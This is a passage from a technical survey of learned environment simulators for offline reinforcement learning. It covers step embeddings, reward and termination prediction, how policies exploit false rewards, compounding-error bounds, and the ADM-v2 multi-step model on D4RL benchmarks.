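Seventy per cent of the rows depend on 28% of the data. The late rows would still get plenty of updates, because OTTO trains for 2.1 million updates on batches of 64 windows, which here would mean visiting each recorded step about 10,000 times. But the data for those rows has little variety. At step 800 there are only 100 examples, and the step number together with a rough torso height may be enough to identify the episode. The model can then memorise what happened next without learning the physics, and it will do poorly on a new episode. OTTO uses dropout and weight decay, which make this less likely but don't rule it out.

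The last column shows a second problem. Every example after step 300 comes from a policy that keeps its balance, so a late step number also indicates a good policy. The state and action determine what happens next, whichever policy chose the action, so this would not mislead a perfect simulator. But a simulator that predicts falls poorly can lower its training error by learning that torsos stay up after step 300. If a policy that balances poorly then acts from a state labelled step 800, the simulator will tend to predict that the torso stays upright and that the policy receives rewards it wouldn't earn.

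Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) found in *Online Decision Transformer* that a trajectory's return is highly correlated with its length in many D4RL datasets with rewards at every step.

Steps beyond the end of the table have no vector, so the program needs a substitute. *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning* (2026) compares several substitutes for a robot policy, in episodes up to three times the longest in training. Its preferred method reuses the last row for all later steps, and performance held steady or improved. However, a longer episode also gives the robot more time to finish its task, which could hide some of the harm from reusing the row. OTTO avoids the problem because its roll-outs replay stretches of recorded episodes with altered actions, so they never run past a recorded step number.

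An online agent would also meet the missing-row problem, because nearly all its episodes are short early in training and the late rows stay close to their random starting values. When the policy improves enough to reach step 300 for the first time, the simulator has to predict with an untrained vector added to every token. New data soon train that row, and the link between late steps and good behaviour changes as the mix of policies changes. With a fixed dataset, the rows with little training data and the misleading link both remain.

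### Tests on policies and value functions

The ablations in the OTTO paper and its appendix cover the ensemble, the uncertainty correction, the size of the action noise and the amount of generated data, but not the step embedding. No published study seems to have removed a step embedding from an environment simulator and measured the change in prediction error. Almost all the available tests of step embeddings concern policies or value functions, and their results conflict.

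Zheng and Grover's team trained Decision Transformers on offline data and then fine-tuned them with 200,000 steps of new interaction. On the Walker2D medium dataset, fine-tuning worked better on average over ten training runs without the step embedding, at every learning rate and weight decay they compared. They dropped the embedding for fine-tuning on all eight datasets from the Gym robots but kept it on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal. Following their work, *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) also omits it on Gym tasks.

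Their explanation relies on the return-to-go. On the Gym robots, it shrinks as rewards come in, so it already roughly indicates how far the episode has run. But in AntMaze it stays the same until the robot reaches the goal. The explanation doesn't apply to OTTO's simulator, which receives no return-to-go.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the best settings for Hopper and Ant included the embedding for purely offline training but not for online fine-tuning. This difference is more interesting for simulators. It is what one would expect if the step number had become tied to the old data's mix of policies, but it is only a hint, because they also changed other settings, including the number of offline updates and, for Hopper, the history length at test time.

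Carroll, Paradise and colleagues (2022), in *Uni[MASK]*, trained Transformers to fill in missing parts of trajectories. They report that adding step information to every token "greatly increases the tendency of the model to overfit". They instead numbered positions within the window and supplied the time only once, alongside the target return. They give no separate figures for this change. The closest comparison is in a maze task with hidden velocities, where a Decision Transformer trained to imitate the recorded actions earned a reward of 1.13 with five steps of history and 1.58 with ten. A GPT model with the new encoding earned 2.66 and 2.74. Imitation uses no target return, so the encoding is the main stated difference between the models, although their implementations may differ in other ways.

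Carroll and colleagues also trained their models to predict next states in a small grid world, so their remark about overfitting is the closest thing to evidence on a simulator, though they don't break it down by task. They avoided the standard MuJoCo robots partly because a network that had completely memorised a single trajectory could still score fairly well on them. If so, good scores on Hopper or Walker2D are weak evidence that a step embedding does no harm.

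Step embeddings seemed to help in *Think Before You Act* (Mezghani, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2023). Its policy imitates an expert in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and sees only the seven-by-seven area in front of it. On the hardest level, which can require several tasks in a set order, the policy succeeded 73.6% of the time with embeddings of the episode step and 57.8% with embeddings of the position in the context window. The standard errors were 8.0 and 3.9 points, so the gap is suggestive at best. On an easy level, the two success rates were within a point of each other.

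Mezghani and colleagues also trained a version that writes short captions between its actions. Its success rate on the hardest level was 78.1% when the embedding encoded position in the context window, 79.6% when it encoded the environment step, and 85.2% when it encoded a count of both captions and actions. They suspect that a caption and an action are hard to tell apart when they share a step vector. The robot policy in *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning* lost about 20% of its performance when the step number was fixed at zero.

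Esslinger, Platt and Amato (2022), in *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, tested positional encodings in a network that estimates the value of each action from the last 50 observations. The encodings mark each observation's position in that window, so the results concern the order of observations, not how far the episode has run. The figures are success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs.

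| Encoding | Grid-world memory task | Card-matching game | Hallway navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 75.2 | 89.8 | 98.3 |
| Sines and cosines | 83.1 | 85.5 | 92.0 |
| None | 85.5 | 70.8 | 99.0 |

Only the card game clearly needed an encoding. Esslinger and colleagues regard the three versions as comparable on the other two tasks. In a test with a single training run, *Skill-JEPA* (2026) similarly reports no improvement from adding position embeddings to the part of a world-model planner that compresses a short series of actions.

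If a model does need the step number, a formula may serve better than a table. *Hierarchical Prompt Decision Transformer* (2024) got better results from Time2Vec than from a table, and attributes this to Time2Vec's smaller number of parameters. Time2Vec computes the embedding from a linear term and sine waves with learned frequencies, so at a width of 128 it needs 256 learned numbers instead of 128,000. *Scene Memory Transformer for Embodied Agents in Long-Horizon Tasks* (2019) found exponential functions of the step better than sinusoidal ones for covering and searching an area, and about equal for roaming. Both studies again tested policies rather than simulators. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) found that rotary encodings generalised best to longer inputs, but its model reasons about cause and effect in text.

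The positive results for step embeddings transfer to simulators less well than the negative ones. A policy may need to know the time even when the physics never changes, because the best action can depend on how many steps remain or which parts of a task are done, whereas the next state depends on neither. But a model can use the step number to memorise its training data whatever it predicts. For a simulator of Hopper or Walker2D, numbering steps by their position in the context window, rather than in the episode, therefore looks like the safer default.

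### An experiment that would settle it

To test this directly, researchers could train versions of OTTO's state model that differ only in their encoding: the step table, a 20-row position table, rotary encodings, or the step and position tables together. Each version would need several training runs on the same D4RL datasets, with whole episodes held out for testing. Reporting the error after one predicted step and after 50, separately for early and late parts of the episode, would show whether the rows with little training data make predictions worse.

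Another check takes less compute because it needs no retraining. One can relabel a held-out window from steps 801 to 820 as steps 51 to 70 and compare the model's predictions under the two labels. Hopper's physics gives the same next state in both cases, so any difference is an error that the step embedding introduced.

One could test whether the model treats a high step number as a sign of a good policy by starting the real Hopper program from a state recorded at step 800 and letting a clumsy policy act for 50 steps. The simulator would get the same starting history, actions and step numbers. If it predicts fewer falls than occur in the real program, and the version with a position table doesn't, the step embedding is the cause.

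The experiment also needs a case where knowing the step number should help, such as the Hopper with weakening motors. There the model with the step table should do better, and its advantage should be larger with a history of one step than with 20. If it didn't do better, the model would not be using its step embedding, and equal results on ordinary Hopper would be little evidence about the risks.

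## Predicting rewards and the end of an episode

An agent that practises inside a simulator needs predicted states, a reward for every step and a signal that ends the episode. On Hopper, the reward and the end signal add only two numbers to the state's eleven, but they matter more than their number suggests because training searches for the actions with the highest total predicted reward. DreamerV3 learns inside a recurrent simulator, and its policy's whole training signal passes through the reward predictor, as Lee, Abbeel and Lee point out in *DreamSmooth* (2023).

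### Reward errors and state errors

An error in a predicted state hurts the policy only if it changes a later reward, the policy's next action or when the episode ends. If the simulator gets the angle of Hopper's foot wrong by 0.01 radians in mid-air, the return may hardly change. When the torso's tilt is 0.195 radians, the same error in the tilt can make the simulator end the episode wrongly, because the limit is 0.2. The theory in *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) implies that models with similar total error can differ substantially in how well they support decisions.

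A reward error goes straight into the return. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, bound the gap between a policy's discounted return in the real environment, $J$, and in the simulator, $\hat J$:

$$|J-\hat J|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma}+C\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ are the largest one-step errors in reward and state. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward error of 0.05 at every step can shift the return by 5, out of 380 for steady hopping at 2.8 metres per second. The factor $C$ depends on how sharply the next state, the reward and the policy respond to small changes, so a state error can count for very little or a lot. The bound is only a rough guide. It held in all 525 test cases, but in the median case it was about 65 times the actual gap. It also requires that small differences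 between states hardly grow from step to step, which is not true of a robot losing its balance.

Timor and colleagues also show that with REINFORCE, a standard method for training policies, random reward noise with a mean of zero averages out over many roll-outs, but systematic error does not. More roll-outs don't remove the mistakes of OTTO and TWM, because these models return one fixed reward for a given history and so repeat a mistake whenever the policy comes back to the same situation.

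Even a perfect reward predictor would not make a simulator safe to optimise against. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks some policy above another when the real environment ranks them in the opposite order. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, even if the simulator uses the real reward rule and differs only in its transition function. However, the definition includes reversals by tiny margins, so the theorem doesn't show how much return a policy would lose.

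### Reading the reward off the action token

Like the next state, the reward $r_t$ depends on the action, so IRIS predicts it from the output at the token $a_t$. It uses the same output for the end of the episode, which it represents as $d_t=1$:

$$\hat r_t\sim p(r_t\mid z_{\le t},a_{\le t}),\qquad \hat d_t\sim p(d_t\mid z_{\le t},a_{\le t}),$$

where $z$ stands for the image tokens. The simulator then generates the next frame without taking the predicted reward into account. If a shot has a 50% chance of hitting, and the history doesn't settle the outcome, IRIS can predict the reward for a hit and then draw a frame in which the target is intact.

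Kim's simulator avoids this by inserting the reward as a token after the action and predicting the next state from the output at that token. The token has six possible values, one for each combination of the reward's sign (−1, 0 or 1) and whether the episode ends.

TWM also adds its predicted rewards to the history, but each one affects only later steps because TWM predicts the reward and the next state from the same output. When Robine and colleagues removed rewards from the input, scores fell clearly in some Atari games and stayed about the same in others, probably because states and actions were enough there. Past rewards should help most when they record something the current image lacks, such as whether the player has already unlocked a Craftax achievement. However, a false reward also enters the history, and later predictions rely on it as if it were correct. Language models used as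 simulators can similarly mislead a policy. In a text game described in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), one rejected the action "dance" but awarded ten points for it, and the policy tried "sing" next.

### Squared error or classes

Squared error trains a model to predict the average outcome. This is a problem for states but works for rewards when training a policy, because the return is a sum and its expected value depends only on the mean of each reward. A prediction of 0.5 for the 50% shot is therefore correct. TWM models the reward as a normal distribution and uses its mean, which is equivalent to using squared error if the variance is fixed. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) does this for continuous rewards and predicts classes for sparse ones. Micheli and colleagues likewise choose between squared error and cross-entropy depending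 on the game's rewards.

Squared error works poorly when rewards differ greatly in size. In Lee and colleagues' version of RoboDesk, a set of tasks for a robot arm, ordinary steps earn between 0 and 10 and each completed task earns 300. Predicting 0 for a completed task adds 90,000 to the loss, as much as an error of 10 on each of 900 steps. On Atari, researchers commonly keep only the sign of the reward and train with cross-entropy over −1, 0 and 1. This fixes the scale but removes the difference between a reward of 10 and a reward of 200.

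The simulator in *Horizon Imagination* (2026) instead predicts rewards on a compressed scale, $\operatorname{symlog}(r)=\operatorname{sign}(r)\ln(1+|r|)$, which turns 10 into 2.4 and 300 into 5.7. Combined with squared error, this scale makes predictions of uncertain rewards too low. If the reward is equally likely to be 300 or 0, the best prediction is 2.85, which converts back to about 16, although the average reward is 150.

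World models sometimes work better when they predict only part of the reward. In Craftax, players earn 1 for each new achievement and gain or lose 0.1 for each health point they gain or lose. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* got better results by ignoring health and predicting only whether the player had unlocked an achievement.

### When one step in a hundred earns a reward

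Suppose a dataset has 10,000 steps, of which 100 earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn nothing. A predictor that always outputs zero is right 99% of the time, and a policy trained on it learns nothing. More informative measures are *precision*, the share of predicted rewards that are real, and *recall*, the share of real rewards that the model predicts. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

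where $TP$ counts correctly predicted rewards, $FP$ false rewards and $FN$ missed ones.

| Predictor | Rewards found | False rewards | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| A | 80 | 40 | 99.4% | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 99.6% | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Predictor A's false rewards can mislead policy optimisation, even though it predicts only 20 too many rewards on the recorded data, 120 instead of 100. Suppose all 40 false rewards come from one situation, such as a character pushing against a locked door. A policy that walks to the door and keeps pushing gets a predicted reward at nearly every step, or almost 10,000 in 10,000 steps, but no real reward. A policy that earns a real reward every 20 steps collects 500 in the same time, of which predictor A predicts about 400. Optimising for predicted reward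 will therefore favour pushing against the door. Predictor B has the same F1 but an eighth as many false rewards, so there are fewer such situations to find, although one is enough to mislead the optimisation.

This is why Kim selected reward predictors by their precision on real rewards, and considered missed rewards the more benign error. (Kim also found a correlation of 0.414 between the predictors' F1 and the policies' scores.) Scattered misses are benign because they lower the predicted return of good behaviour without changing which behaviour is best, but missing a whole kind of reward is not. In RoboDesk, for example, DreamerV3's predictor didn't reliably detect the completion of the second task, and the policy got stuck after learning the first.

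Lee and colleagues blame squared error for such omissions, because predicting a reward one step early gives a larger error than not predicting it at all. That is true if the model predicts the full reward at a single step, but it can also spread the prediction over several steps. If a reward of 1 is equally likely to fall on any of five steps, the total squared error is 1 for always predicting zero, 1.6 on average for predicting the full reward at one step, and 0.8 for predicting 0.2 at each step. So squared error does favour predictions with the right total, but only slightly, and with 20 possible steps the advantage over predicting zero falls from 20% to 5%. Absolute error does favour predicting zero, which may be why it made performance on RoboDesk significantly worse. DreamerV3 also missed the rewards with its usual loss, a form of cross-entropy.

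Enlarging the reward network made almost no difference. Drawing half of the training sequences from those with sparse rewards helped, but less than Lee and colleagues' own method, which spreads each recorded reward over neighbouring steps before training. However, *SLOPE* (2026) found no significant gain from this smoothing with a different agent on robot-arm tasks.

In Crafter, a survival game on which Craftax is modelled, smoothing the rewards improved the detection of 15 out of 19 achievements, but the policy got worse when the smoothing spread rewards both forwards and backwards in time. Lee and colleagues suspect that false rewards are the cause. When rewards are spread backwards, the model learns to predict a reward before the achievement, so a policy can get the reward without finishing. A comparison of three variants of the smoothing supports this explanation. Spreading rewards only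 to later steps produced fewer false rewards and the best policy, while spreading them only to earlier steps produced the worst policy.

False and missed rewards should also have different effects online and offline. Online, a policy that pursues a false reward collects the data that correct the model's error. A missed reward is harder to correct because the policy has no reason to return to it and so collects few new examples. Offline, false rewards are the greater danger because the policy can keep learning to pursue them without any new data to correct the model.

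### A fallen robot that keeps scoring

Recorded Hopper episodes stop when the robot falls, so the data contain almost no steps with the robot on the ground. Nearly every recorded reward includes a bonus of 1 for staying upright, and a reward predictor can fit the data by always adding it. If the simulator fails to end the episode when the robot falls, such a predictor keeps adding the bonus.

A robot that hops at 2.8 metres per second and falls at step 100 has a real return of 380. If the simulator misses the fall and predicts a motionless robot for the remaining 900 steps, the predicted return is 1,280. If it instead predicts that the robot keeps moving at its old speed, the predicted return is 3,800, the same as for a full episode of hopping. The policy then gains no predicted return by keeping the robot balanced, and a forward dive may score best if it raises the predicted speed.

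The usual remedy is to add a termination output trained with cross-entropy. *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) does this in its simulator for Hopper, Walker2D and other robots that can fail early. The original Dreamer had no such output. *Maximum Entropy Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that Dreamer failed completely on versions of Hopper and Walker2D, and attributes the failure to the missing termination model. Changes meant to address the problem raised the score above zero.

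IRIS stops a roll-out when it predicts the end of the episode. TWM instead predicts a discount factor for each step, which should be zero at the end of an episode, and multiplies these factors along the roll-out. The planner in *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) uses a similar soft cut-off because abrupt stops based on noisy predictions made its value estimates vary too much. With a soft cut-off, the predicted probability of an end determines how much reward a fallen robot can still earn. If the reward is one point per step and we ignore the ordinary discount, the robot earns one more point on average when that probability is 0.5 per step, and 19 more when it is 0.05.

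Episode ends are even rarer than rewards, so some training programs give them extra weight, which inflates their predicted probability. With a weight of 1,000, a true probability of 0.001 becomes a prediction of about 0.5, and half of all roll-outs would stop at that step. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting $\ln 1000\approx6.9$ from the logit, the number the network converts into a probability.

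Kim also chose termination predictors by precision, to prevent premature endings. Where rewards are positive, as on Hopper, premature endings are less exploitable than missed ones, because a premature ending makes the policy avoid a harmless situation, while a missed one lets it collect reward after the episode should have ended. In *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott describe a simulated agent that learned to stay at the border where the model already predicted a reward but not yet the end of the episode.

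The rule for ending an episode is known for Hopper, so a simpler solution is to check the predicted height and tilt at every step. OTTO's simulator has only a state model and a reward model, and without such a check a generated trajectory would continue past a fall.

### One network or two

OTTO uses a separate Transformer to predict rewards, which trains on squared error, like the state model, and has its own history length. The OTTO preprint, *Offline Trajectory Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), reports that a shared model for states and rewards did no better, but gives no figures. Sharing saves computation and lets the reward prediction use features already learned for predicting states, but the two losses compete. Kim gave the reward loss a weight of only 0.00001 in his Transformer, and replaced its reward output with separate classifiers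 for training policies. The classifiers were the same for every size of simulator, so that differences between policies reflected only the predicted states.

*Horizon Imagination* argues on practical grounds for separating reward and termination prediction from state prediction. The transition function stays the same when the task changes, so one large state model can serve many tasks, each with its own small reward and termination network. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* only partly separates them. It trains the state model first, freezes it, and then trains a small network on its internal features to predict rewards and episode ends.

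A separate reward model still depends on the state model, because during a roll-out it takes predicted states as input. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) splits the reward error into two parts. The reward model's own error grows in proportion to the horizon, while the error inherited from wrong states can grow with the square of the horizon. In long roll-outs, a false reward may therefore come from the state model. *WoVR* (2026) describes simulated robot trajectories that drift into false successes this way, and keeps some roll-outs short by starting them close to the decisive moments.

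### Measuring reward error separately

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports state and reward errors separately for eight-step roll-outs on Walker2D. It compares a conventional one-step model with one that predicts the whole sequence at once, using five trained models of each kind and 100 sequences per model. The sequence model had clearly lower errors, especially at later steps. These are mean squared errors on recorded actions with a dense reward, and their average can be small even if the model badly overestimates the rewards of a few rare actions.

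For tasks that either succeed or fail, researchers can count false successes directly. The reward model in *WMPO* (2025) scores short clips of a simulated robot video, and a trajectory counts as a success if any clip exceeds a threshold, so each clip adds another chance of a false success. If that chance were 1% for each clip, independently, a failed trajectory with 50 clips would pass about 39% of the time. The real figure would be lower because the model's errors on overlapping clips are related, but the threshold still has to be strict.

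*Rollback* (2026) measured false successes separately from image quality by replaying 40 failed robot episodes in its simulator. The reward model labelled none of them a success, but with only 40 trials, this result is compatible with a false-success rate of up to about 7%. The replays used actions from real attempts, so they provide little evidence about actions that a policy has learned by optimising against the reward model. Testing such actions requires running the optimised policy in the real environment and comparing predicted and real rewards at each step, which offline learning rules out.

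## How prediction errors grow along a simulated trajectory

The usual training loss only measures predictions made from true histories, so it never penalises a simulator for predicting badly from the slightly wrong states it generates during a roll-out. Suppose a Hopper simulator predicts a torso angle 0.001 radians too far forward. The next prediction starts from that angle and adds a new error. Gravity also pulls a tilted torso further over, so the original error grows.

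Let $e_t$ be the distance between the predicted and the real state after $t$ steps, $\varepsilon$ the largest error that the simulator adds in one step, and $K$ the factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two nearby states. Then

$$e_{t+1}\le K e_t+\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_H\le\varepsilon\,(1+K+\dots+K^{H-1}).$$

If $K=0.9$, the error never exceeds $10\varepsilon$. After 50 steps, it can reach $50\varepsilon$ if $K=1$ and about $1{,}164\varepsilon$ if $K=1.1$. A toppling robot is an example of $K>1$. In practice, $\varepsilon$ also tends to rise during the roll-out because the predicted states drift away from those in the training data.

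### A bound on the error in return

The standard bound measures the simulator's error by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose that, for every state and action, the simulator's distribution over next states is within $\delta$ of the real one. Run the same policy in both, and pair the two trajectories so that they coincide for as long as possible. At each step they separate with probability at most $\delta$, so after $t$ steps they have separated with probability at most $t\delta$. If rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, the expected rewards at step $t$ differ by at most $2r_{\max}t\delta$. Adding up the discounted differences gives

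$$|J-\hat J|\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,2r_{\max}\,t\delta\;=\;\frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.001$, the bound is $19.8\,r_{\max}$. The largest possible return is $100\,r_{\max}$, so this per-step error could change the return by up to about a fifth of its maximum. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces this kind of result, called the "simulation lemma", to Kearns and Singh (2002). It notes that model error is multiplied by the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10,000 here.

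The bound is loose. The factor of 2 is unnecessary if rewards are never negative, and removing it leaves $9.9\,r_{\max}$. The term $t\delta$ also grows without limit although a probability can't exceed 1, so *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) caps it at 1. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) argues that older bounds are vacuous at large discount factors because they treat these probabilities crudely, and derives a bound that grows less than linearly with the model's error. Replacing $t\delta$ with $1-(1-\delta)^t$ makes the bound grow this way. With $\delta=0.01$ and no negative rewards, the old bound is $99\,r_{\max}$, nearly the maximum possible return, and the new one is about $50\,r_{\max}$.

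For robots, the choice of total variation matters more than either of these corrections, because it doesn't account for how far the predicted state is from the real one. Hopper's physics is deterministic and OTTO predicts a single next state, so if that prediction is wrong by a millionth of a radian, the two distributions don't overlap and $\delta=1$, which makes the bound $19{,}800\,r_{\max}$. The bound also uses the worst possible rewards for every step after the simulated trajectory separates from the real one, although a hopper whose foot is slightly out of place usually gets almost the same reward. The bound is therefore a guide to how errors can scale with the horizon, but a poor estimate of their size.

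### The Trajectory Transformer over 100 steps

Long roll-outs matter because distant rewards contribute substantially to the return. Janner (2023) calculates in *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* that a one-step model needs a 299-step roll-out to cover 95% of the discounted future at $\gamma=0.99$.

Janner and colleagues compared the Trajectory Transformer with the simulator from PETS, a planning method. PETS uses an ensemble of feedforward networks, each of which predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state from the current state and action. Both simulators learned from data from a single trained policy controlling a simulated humanoid. The researchers varied the number and size of the ensemble's networks but couldn't get it to predict accurately for more than a few dozen steps. Over 100 steps, the ensemble produced physically implausible movements, while the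 Transformer's trajectories looked the same as real ones.

History explains little of this advantage, because the version with almost no memory kept most of it. The other possible causes are binning the values, predicting dimensions one by one, and the network itself. The experiment changed all three at once, so their effects can't be separated.

Binning could help by removing small errors. If a predicted velocity lands in the right bin, the next input is exactly what the true velocity would have produced. Bins also keep every value within the range of the training data, so values can't grow without bound during a roll-out. Predicting dimensions one by one could help by keeping the joints consistent with each other, so that the next prediction doesn't start from an impossible pose. Testing a Trajectory Transformer that uses bins but samples each dimension independently would show which matters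 more.

The way actions were chosen may also have helped keep the predictions accurate. A one-step model usually gets its actions from a policy that reacts to each predicted state, whereas the Trajectory Transformer generates the actions itself. On Hopper, its action predictions attended more to past actions than to past states, so an error in a predicted state might change the next action less than it would if a separate policy chose it. The roll-outs also followed the recorded behaviour throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that the simulator would stay accurate for 100 steps under a new policy.

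### Feeding predictions back less often

Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ADM-v2*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, reduce compounding with a recurrent network that predicts up to $m$ steps ahead from one state. An encoder turns the state into a hidden vector, a recurrent unit updates the vector with one action at a time, and a decoder turns each updated vector into a predicted state and reward:

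$$h_t=\mathrm{enc}(s_t),\qquad h_{t+k}=g(h_{t+k-1},a_{t+k-1}),\qquad (\hat s_{t+k},\hat r_{t+k})\sim\mathrm{dec}(h_{t+k}),\qquad k=1,\dots,m.$$

After $m$ actions, the simulator encodes its latest predicted state and starts again. With $m=5$, a 1,000-step roll-out restarts from a predicted state 199 times, compared with 999 times for a one-step model. Training covers every prediction distance from 1 to $m$ steps, so the loss includes the errors that appear after several actions. The original Any-step Dynamics Model (ADM) also predicted several steps ahead, but it fed the starting state into the recurrent unit again with every action.

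Errors can still build up between restarts because the hidden vector carries them from one update to the next, although training penalises their effect on the prediction. In a roll-out with a policy, each action also depends on a predicted state, so a wrong state can lead to a wrong action.

Let $\delta_{\max}$ be the largest total variation error at any distance from 1 to $m$ steps. After $n$ windows of $m$ steps, the simulated and real distributions differ by at most $n\delta_{\max}$. Leaving out the terms for a change of policy, Lin and colleagues' bound is

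$$|J-\hat J|\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma\,r_{\max}\,\delta_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^m)}.$$

With $m=1$ this is the one-step bound. If $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta_{\max}=0.001$, increasing $m$ from 1 to 5 lowers the bound from $19.8\,r_{\max}$ to about $4.0\,r_{\max}$. However, predicting five steps ahead is harder than predicting one, and the bound improves only if the direct five-step prediction has less than 4.9 times the error of a one-step prediction, which here means $\delta_{\max}<0.0049$.

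Lin and colleagues found a value of $m$ that met this condition on almost all of twelve D4RL datasets. They measured errors in predicted states instead of total variation, so the result supports the idea but doesn't verify the bound. To train policies, they used values from 2 to 6 steps. On most HalfCheetah datasets they used only 2, which at best halves the bound.

*Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off. As the horizon grows, recursive prediction becomes less accurate and direct prediction becomes harder to learn. Its model jumps straight to the state after $K$ actions. *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) chains jumps of different lengths, for example long ones at first and shorter ones near the end. Both models skip the states in between. This suits a planner that compares fixed lists of actions, but a policy needs each state to choose its next action, and ADM-v2 supplies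 all of them.

### A thousand steps without a Transformer

Lin and colleagues tested full episodes by running the recorded actions from 100 held-out trajectories in each of the twelve datasets through five simulators for up to 1,000 steps. The simulators were ADM-v2, ADM, an ensemble of one-step networks, a recurrent network that takes a history of states and actions, and a version of Dreamer adapted to states instead of images. ADM-v2 had the lowest error in most cases, and its error on Hopper's medium dataset had not diverged by the end. The paper plots the errors on a logarithmic scale and gives no table. The test is especially hard on Hopper, because the actions are fixed and don't adjust to correct a growing tilt, as a policy's would.

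DOPE, a benchmark for estimating how well policies perform without running them in the real environment, is a more practical test. Lin and colleagues ran each policy inside the simulators for full episodes and averaged the returns. The table below shows averages over 15 datasets. Rank correlation measures how well the estimated order of the policies matches the real one, and regret is the return lost by picking the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best one. Of five methods that use no simulator, fitted Q-evaluation had the lowest average error and regret.

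| Method | Error relative to the range of returns | Rank correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM-v2 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| ADM | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Recurrent network with history | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| One-step ensemble | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Adapted Dreamer | 0.62 | −0.05 | 0.54 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

ADM-v2's return estimates can be useful for ranking policies even when they are wrong. On Hopper's medium dataset, its error was 0.58, about the same as the ensemble's 0.59, but its rank correlation was 0.89. On Walker2D's expert dataset, it mostly failed to rank the policies correctly, with a correlation of 0.15.

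Lin and colleagues also trained new policies inside the simulators, with an uncertainty penalty on the rewards. The next table gives average normalised scores on the twelve D4RL datasets and on nine from NeoRL, another offline benchmark. The scores for short roll-outs come from earlier methods that use the same kind of simulator.

| Simulator | D4RL, short roll-outs | D4RL, full episodes | NeoRL, short roll-outs | NeoRL, full episodes |
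|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM-v2 | – | 87.6 | – | 79.0 |
| ADM | 81.0 | 56.4 | 64.0 | 47.8 |
| Recurrent network with history | – | 51.9 | – | 58.1 |
| One-step ensemble | 70.3 | 36.5 | 28.5 | 32.4 |
| Adapted Dreamer | – | 4.5 | – | 17.3 |

MOREC, the best earlier method in the comparison, scored 83.7 on D4RL and 70.3 on NeoRL with short roll-outs. Over full episodes, the network with a history did better than the one-step ensemble but much worse than ADM-v2. This suggests that feeding predictions back less often helps more than giving the simulator a longer history made up of predictions.

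These scores also depend on the penalty, whose coefficient Lin and colleagues set separately for each dataset, from 0.05 to 100. On Hopper's medium dataset, full episodes in ADM-v2 led to scores between 52 and 108, depending on the coefficient. With a coefficient of 50, the one-step ensemble scored 103.8 and ADM-v2 scored 107.5, so a strong penalty can make up for most of the ensemble's errors on that dataset. On Walker2D's medium dataset, however, ADM-v2 scored 111.6 and the ensemble 27.0 in the main results.

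ADM-v2 shows that a simulator can be useful over 1,000 steps without using a Transformer, dividing values into bins or predicting dimensions one at a time. The comparison includes no Transformer, so it doesn't show that recurrent networks are better than Transformers. The method doesn't require a recurrent unit, since a Transformer could also learn to predict the state after each action from one state followed by several actions.

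### Estimating uncertainty from different starting points

ADM-v2 also provides an uncertainty estimate without an ensemble. Suppose $m=3$. The simulator can predict state 13 from state 12 and one action, from state 11 and two actions, or from state 10 and three actions. It computes such predictions in parallel, picks one at random to continue the roll-out, and uses their spread as a measure of uncertainty:

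$$U(s_t,a_t)=\Big\lVert\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big(\sigma_k^2+\mu_k^2\big)-\bar\mu^2\Big\rVert_1,$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $k$-th prediction and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The estimate is high if the predictions disagree or if each of them is individually uncertain.

On Hopper's medium dataset, ADM-v2's error estimate had a correlation of 0.93 with the simulator's actual error over full episodes, compared with 0.58 for disagreement within the one-step ensemble. Across nine datasets, the correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.93 for ADM-v2 and from 0.54 to 0.74 for the ensemble. Over only ten steps on the Hopper dataset, ADM-v2's correlation was 0.98 and the ensemble's was 0.93. Ensemble disagreement is therefore a good indicator of error in short roll-outs but a much weaker one in long roll-outs.

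Lin and colleagues prove that a large enough multiple of $U$ bounds the error in the value estimates, but the proof assumes that $U$ bounds the simulator's error up to a constant. High correlations make that assumption more plausible but don't guarantee it, because all the predictions come from one network and can all give the same wrong state.

### A Transformer against a diffusion model

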